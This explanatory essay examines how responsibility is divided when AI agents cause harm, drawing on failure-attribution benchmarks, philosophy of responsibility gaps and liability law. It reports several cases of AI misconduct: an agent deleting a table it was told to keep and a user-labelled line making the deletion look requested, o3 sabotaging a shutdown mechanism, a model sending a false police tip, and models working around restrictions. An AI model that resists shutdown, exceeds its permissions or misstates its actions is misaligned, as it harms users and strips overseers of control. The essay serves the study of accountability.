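In another invented example, a pharmacy uses three AI agents to produce a leaflet about a children's medicine. A planner lists the facts, a writer turns them into text, and a checker approves or rejects the result. The pharmacy has to recall the leaflet if it goes out with any error. The table gives each agent's degree of responsibility for a recall in three cases.

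| What happened | Planner | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner gives the wrong dose, the writer copies it and the checker approves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The planner gives the wrong dose, the writer adds a wrong age limit and the checker approves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The planner gives the wrong dose, the writer copies it, and three checkers vote, with two approvals needed and all three approving | 1 | 0 | 1/2 each |

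In the first case, either a correct dose or a rejection would have prevented the recall, so the planner and the checker each have a degree of 1. In the second, correcting the dose would have left the wrong age limit, so it would have prevented the recall only if the writer's error had been corrected too. The checker alone could still have stopped both errors. In the third, one checker's rejection would have left two approvals, so its rejection would have changed the outcome only if one other checker had also changed its vote.

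The calculation uses a record of what each agent did and a rule for how their work combined, so it doesn't depend on whether the writer would recognise its own paragraph.

Engineers often use simpler rules that attribute an error to a single source. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) studies a real pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic. Its rule traces an error to the earliest stage whose mistake went unrepaired. In the first leaflet case, the rule would select the planner and ignore the checker's part in the recall.

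Du and Chen (2026), in *AUDITA*, suggest that this omission matters. They ran a pipeline in which three agents solved school mathematics problems and a fourth, the aggregator, combined their answers. In 91% to 98% of the failures, depending on the set of runs, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had combined the answers in the way it was required to. They also simulated 300 robot accidents in which nobody was at fault. Language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

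Du and Chen's system requires each agent to sign its messages with a cryptographic key, so the record shows who wrote what even if the agents cannot tell. If Ana's harness had done this, the line in the summary would have carried the agent's signature, not Ana's, whatever its label. The degrees of responsibility the system assigned were off by an average of 0.17 or less, against 0.59 for a language-model judge. But Du and Chen scored every method against degrees based on Chockler and Halpern's definition, which their own system also uses. The comparison therefore shows that the system computes what it is meant to, but not that this is the right way to divide responsibility.

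### Finding the step that mattered

The leaflet case is easy because we already know who made which mistake. In a real record, somebody has to find the mistakes. Researchers call this failure attribution, and usually ask which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step it made the decisive error.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into success. This is the but-for test, with a rule that selects the earliest act when several pass it.

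Zhang and colleagues then had language models read each record all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step.

The scores were low partly because the records contained only what the agents wrote, not what they had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete records of 220 failures. On these, a language-model agent that could search the record identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and other background information, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. In all these tests, the model also knew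 the correct answer to the task.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure became unavoidable. If a later agent is supposed to catch mistakes, the failure is still avoidable until that agent misses the mistake. So if the planner gives the wrong dose and the checker approves it, the decisive step is the planner's in Who&When but the checker's in TraceElephant. An accuracy score therefore measures how often a method agrees with one particular definition. When no single correction would have prevented the failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the mistake whose correction would have reduced the failure most.

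Later methods do considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards through this map. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct ranking of films, but another agent overlooked an entry and counted five films instead of six. DeFA picked out the step where the second agent made this mistake, as the human experts had. With each of three language models, DeFA identified the agent and exact step at fault more accurately than seven other methods.

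| Test | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results from Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, reading the complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, also re-running parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro text records, DeFA (89 records for the agent, 300 for the step) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Some of the improvement on Who&When comes from better language models. When Deng and colleagues ran the original halving method on a recent model, it found the step in 37.5% of cases.

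Who&When Pro is much larger than Who&When, with 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers made each one by inserting a single error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This method gives much firmer labels than expert opinion, but the inserted errors may be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time, so it could not compare steps. In the two systems that recorded the agents' reasoning, the classifier found the inserted error in 95% and 100% of cases. In one of these systems, the written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error.

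A high score on Who&When Pro may therefore be a poor measure of how well a method traces errors agents make by themselves. Xu and Gao found that models trained on these labels learned to rely on the point where the reasoning stopped, and their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. DeFA doesn't train on the labels, so it may be less affected, but its 52.7% on Who&When is probably a better guide to ordinary failures. Wang and colleagues report that earlier methods do worse on longer records, with accuracy on Who&When falling from about 15% at 10 steps to almost zero near 100.

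### Re-running the agent

Most of these methods guess what would have happened if a step had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should test this by restoring the agent to a point partway through the task, changing only the history it reads, and letting it continue. Researchers might repair an earlier error, insert one, replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, or keep the words but change who appears to have written them.

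The last of these changes would show how much the user's label contributed to the loss of Ana's orders. Her company could restore the agent to the moment after the summary and run it 20 times with the line under each label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment of this kind. Moving a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory label made the model 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it explicitly.

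Restoring an agent's surroundings exactly can take more than restoring its files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a language model. The restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time, even though the saved files were identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once they did, all 24 runs matched. The final results had been the same even when the runs differed, so anyone who checked only those would have missed the problem. It is unknown how much such differences affect agents that run on language models.

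Investigators may be unable to repeat a run exactly when a company hosts the model on its own servers, so they have to compare how often an outcome occurs over many runs. Re-running can also be expensive, and on TraceElephant it raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### What drove a single agent's action

The same questions arise when there is only one agent, because its action may depend on an instruction, a tool's output, a stored memory or its own earlier reasoning. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, measure how much each item in the record raised the probability of the action. They give the model the record one item at a time and calculate:

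gain = ln(probability of the action with this item) − ln(probability of the action before it)

Suppose the model gives the deletion command a probability of 0.002 when it sees only the harness's standing instructions, and adding the summary raises this to 0.6. The summary's gain is ln(0.6 / 0.002) ≈ 5.7. The method then tests each sentence in the summary by removing it, and by showing it to the model without the other sentences.

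In one case from Qian and colleagues, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund that nobody had requested. The method traced the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. Nothing had visibly failed, so a search for errors would not have caught it. They built only eight such cases, all with one model, Llama-3.1-70B, so the cases show that the method can work but not how often it does.

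Measuring gains has the same trouble with duplicate causes as the but-for test. If the agent read an instruction to delete the table in each of two notes, the first note would get nearly all the gain, because the second would add little to an already high probability. If the analyst instead removed one note at a time, neither would seem to matter. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, both notes are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

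The answer also depends on which aspect of the action needs explaining. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's original request explains which booking it chose. The researchers wrote 1,396 questions about agents' actions, each with one correct source in the record. Their system found the source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best of the leading commercial models they tested. It ranks the possible sources with small open models, so it doesn't need access to the agent's own model. But it traces information through the visible record, which may differ from what caused the agent's model to act.

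In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend this work to refusals and unsafe actions, with more than 1,300 records. They label one main cause for each action and, for some unsafe actions, a chain of further steps.

Tracing an action to its source in the record doesn't show who wrote that source. Any of these methods could correctly trace the deletion of Ana's table to the line "Delete the old orders table" in a user message. An investigator who stopped there would have support for the agent's claim that Ana had asked for the deletion. Only a log kept by the harness, or something like Du and Chen's signatures, would show that the agent had written the line.

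### Which variables and alternatives to include

One objection is that the analyst builds the causal model and can therefore influence the result. In the first leaflet case, the writer has a degree of 0 because the model treats copying the dose as fixed. If the model also includes the possibility that the writer looks up the dose, the writer's failure to do so gets a degree of 1. Halpern accepts the general point. For example, he notes that a model with no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. He also doubts that there is always one right model.

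Even when analysts agree on the variables, the result can depend on which alternatives they allow. In a causal model that records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 if analysts may suppose that she didn't throw and Billy's rock still missed. That is a strange supposition, because Billy's throw was perfectly accurate. If they rule it out, Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

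The choice also affects verdicts in practice. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard for what each agent was supposed to do, 69.8% of the verdicts on who was culpable changed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar effect on language-model judges. In airline tasks where the agent's mistake was an omission, human annotators marked the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. Telling the judge about this convention moved the step it chose, on average, from 14% to 54% of the way through a run in one set, and from 28% to 73% in another.

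Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it shows people what they disagree about. This is a good reply when they disagree about facts. If an analyst leaves the harness out of the causal model for Ana's table, someone can re-run the agent with the label changed and show that the harness mattered. The choice of variables then resembles the choice of reference frame that Abel and colleagues describe.

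This reply is weaker when people disagree about what someone ought to have done. Re-running the pipeline can show that the leaflet would have been correct if the writer had looked up the dose, but not whether looking it up was the writer's job. Similarly, the deletion depended on Ana's login, which gave the agent permission to delete tables. Halpern notes that the law separates causes from background conditions, such as the oxygen that a forest fire needs. Whether Ana's login was a cause or a condition depends partly on whether giving an agent that much access is normal, which the job's log doesn't show.

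## Who answers when an AI agent causes harm

A complete log could show how the agent, the harness and Ana's login each contributed to the deletion, but a customer whose order was deleted wants to know who will fix the problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, there may be nobody who can properly be held responsible for what it does.

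Matthias starts from the familiar condition that people are responsible only for what they could know about and control. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition by deciding in advance how the machine will behave. A learning machine does things its maker could not have foreseen. Its user does not control each act either, and the machine is not a moral agent. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

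The loss of Ana's orders seems to fit. The company that trained the model gave it no rule about deleting tables, the engineers who built the harness never saw her job, and Ana had told the agent to leave the table alone.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias had described only one of several problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
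|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame or punish | No person chose to delete Ana's table |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain and justify what happened | Ana can't tell her customers why the agent did it |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A benefits office uses an agent to close claims and can't give the reasons |
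| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and can carry them out | No engineer thought it their job to keep summaries apart from users' orders |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the harness company pays for the lost orders, Ana still has no explanation to give her customers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing systems for "meaningful human control". Such a system responds to the reasons of the people it serves, and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

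Other philosophers think the gap is overstated, because makers and deployers know in advance that they cannot predict these systems and choose to use them anyway. Someone who lets an excitable dog off the lead beside a busy road has no excuse when a car swerves, even though they could not predict which one would. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that learning machines create a gap only if people fail to set up practices that keep somebody responsible.

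This reply works best for known kinds of harm. By late 2026, coding agents had deleted enough data that anyone who gave one unlimited permission to delete was accepting the risk of losing data. But accepting a small risk for a good reason is a minor fault, even when the damage is large. So the reply may identify someone who should pay for the damage, but no one who deserves as much blame as the victims want to assign. John Danaher called this mismatch the "retribution gap" in 2016, and one danger is that people will blame whoever is at hand.

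### Blame for the nearest person

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the system's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but the automation normally did almost all the flying, so they had little practice at flying by hand at that height. It also returned control to them when the instruments were unreliable. Much of the public discussion centred on pilot error.

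Ana could end up in the same position. The company that sells the agent could point out that she gave it a login with permission to delete, and that she could have stopped the job at any time. But the agent made its requests over several hours, and she never saw the summary. Asking her to approve every command might not help, since someone approving hundreds of commands a day will stop reading them closely. She would then be on record as having approved the commands, with little more control over them than before.

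Experiments suggest that public blame can follow this pattern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too easy on faulty automation.

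In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo studied how people divide blame among an AI system, its users, its programmers and the company behind it. The first of three studies drew on participants' own experiences with AI, and the other two used scenarios based on real events. People who saw the system's mind as more humanlike blamed it more. Joo cautions that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

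An agent that writes "I deleted the table, and I'm so sorry" may well lead people to see a mind in it, although Joo did not test apologies. If so, a company could reduce its share of blame by changing how its agent talks, without making the agent safer. Except in Joo's first study, participants in this research judged short descriptions. Jurors hear evidence and legal instructions, so the size of the effect in court is unknown.

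### How the law avoids the question

Courts can often decide who pays for harm by asking what duty a person or company owed the victim, without deciding whether the action was the AI agent's own.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, is an early example. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

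Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had not explained how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need that information to decide the case. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough to apply to a language model.

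California has since passed a law to the same effect. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The law rules out one defence but does not make anyone liable. Suppose one of Ana's customers sues her company in California over a lost order. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The law still lets it argue that the loss was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the harness company was more at fault. The customer may also have to prove that somebody was careless. So Matthias's worry about makers who cannot foresee what their machines will do still matters, because the company can argue that it could not have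 foreseen the loss.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) goes further for some harms, because an injured person does not have to prove fault, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

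But the directive would not help Ana's company, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data that people use for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on its contracts with the suppliers of the model and the harness. If the two hundred orders were for medicine, a patient who became ill because a delivery never came might have a claim. The directive also keeps a defence for makers who show that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence.

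None of these rules depends on the agent recognising its own acts, but they assume that the victim knows whose system it was. Moffatt knew because the chatbot was on Air Canada's website.

### Which agent acted

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which nobody knows whose system caused the harm. A man asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open models to test nearby equipment. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the connection.

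Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification the law might need. Thin identification connects an AI system's act to a person, much as banking rules require banks to know who is behind an account. Thick identification separates AI agents from one another by finding units that last and have coherent goals of their own.

They argue that thin identification is not enough because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. If a shop assistant attacks a customer and only the employer can be punished, the law gives the assistant no reason to hold back. A penalty can directly influence an AI agent only if it falls on the agent that acted. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whatever happens and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, punishing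 only one will not work, and the law should treat them as a single agent.

What a model's "I" refers to therefore becomes a practical question, and Arbel and colleagues doubt that anyone can answer it by inspection. They instead propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it and be legally required to disclose their ownership, but AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a secret cryptographic key, which an AI manager could use to sign tokens giving other systems limited permissions. One copy's token might let it read network settings, while another's might let it spend up to 100 dollars. Anyone dealing with a copy could check its token without knowing which copy it was, and the signatures would leave a record of who had authorised what.

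Suppose Ana's company sets up an A-corp that runs 20 copies of her agent, each tidying a different customer's database, and the twelfth copy deletes a table it should have kept. Thin identification seems to work here. The token leads to the A-corp, and the public register leads to Ana's company. It doesn't matter whether the copy still exists, or whether it and the fifth copy are one agent or two. The A-corp also could not argue that the copy had exceeded its authority, as employers sometimes can with employees, because the law would treat anything an AI system did in the A-corp's name as the A-corp's own act.

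Thick identification depends on the A-corp having a reason to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 20 copies independently has a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is 20 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $2,000. Checking every copy's work costs $50 per copy, or $1,000 in total, so a manager that wants to keep the A-corp's money should pay for the checks if they would catch more than half of the errors. The twelfth copy would probably be gone before any penalty arrived, but the manager could still give the next batch of copies narrower tokens.

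The calculation changes if the A-corp has only 3,000 dollars. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default, so the A-corp could lose at most 3,000 dollars. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the A-corp's expected loss is about 550 dollars, less than the cost of the checks. Arbel and colleagues respond that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little money for the risks it takes, and that lawmakers could remove limited liability if it caused problems. An insurance requirement might be a simpler solution.

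The proposal also assumes that the systems in charge care about the A-corp's resources and plan ahead to protect them. Arbel and colleagues reason that any goal requires computing power, so managers will share control only with systems that have the same goals, and badly run A-corps will go out of business. This is a prediction, as no A-corps exist yet. It also requires more stable goals than some experiments on language models have found, since a few words in a prompt can change the goals a model appears to have.

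In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when its instructions asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues, who cite these tests, conclude that some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves, in which case 20 copies might count as one agent. But the sentence about the only copy also makes the shutdown sound more dramatic, so the models may have been responding to its tone.

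Some legal scholars reject this approach altogether. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

A more immediate limit is that tokens matter only where somebody checks them. A bank would refuse a payment without a token, but an agent can break into a network or fill in a web form without one. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law may eventually have to require capable agents to operate through A-corps. Even then, an agent could still send messages through a website that accepts them anonymously.

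### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, left a message on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved killings. The model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect.

Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model left the form's optional name and contact fields blank.

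The website's spam filter caught the message, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic took 72 days to find the message in its own records, on 28 September, and told the police department on 7 October. Until then, nobody there knew that an AI system had written it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had the message in their tip records the whole time, but nothing in it pointed to Anthropic. This is a failure of thin identification, and only the company that ran the test could repair it.

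Such cases can be hard to find, even for the company. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems, and found three. It then discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, in which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.

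Anthropic answered for the AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police. It disclosed the tip and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that all of them had minimal impact. It told the police that it had stopped the test and added a further check to future ones. It also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its safeguards. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", and Fox 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* reports that the department is working with the city's law department.

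Responsibility was easy to assign because the maker of the model was also its user. If a member of the public had asked a browser assistant to "try out" the same page, the police would have traced the message to that person first, and they could have taken the blame as the moral crumple zone.

The agent's own words contributed little to the inquiry. The tip was a false first-person report, since neither the model's weights, the instance, nor the assistant character had seen anyone near that street. The model's record of the test was more useful. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic inferred from it that the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026),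 a report on a Russian technology site, quotes the company's warning that a model's own explanations cannot reliably establish its motives.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That fits the case of a research model that submitted a real government form when its practice copy failed to load. It fits the false police tip less well, because nothing had blocked the model. In *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (PhillyVoice), a law professor suggests that the model treated anything not on its list of forbidden actions as acceptable. A human tester with the same list would still have known not to send the police an invented sighting. The professor also points out that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and make such a mistake once in 10,000 tasks, they would make about 100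 mistakes a day.

If a person had sent the tip, it might have been a crime. Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The message fits that description, but the offence requires someone who knew they had no information. Claude is not a legal person, and Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. The company could stop the test, report the tip and change its safeguards, but on these facts there seems to be nobody to convict.
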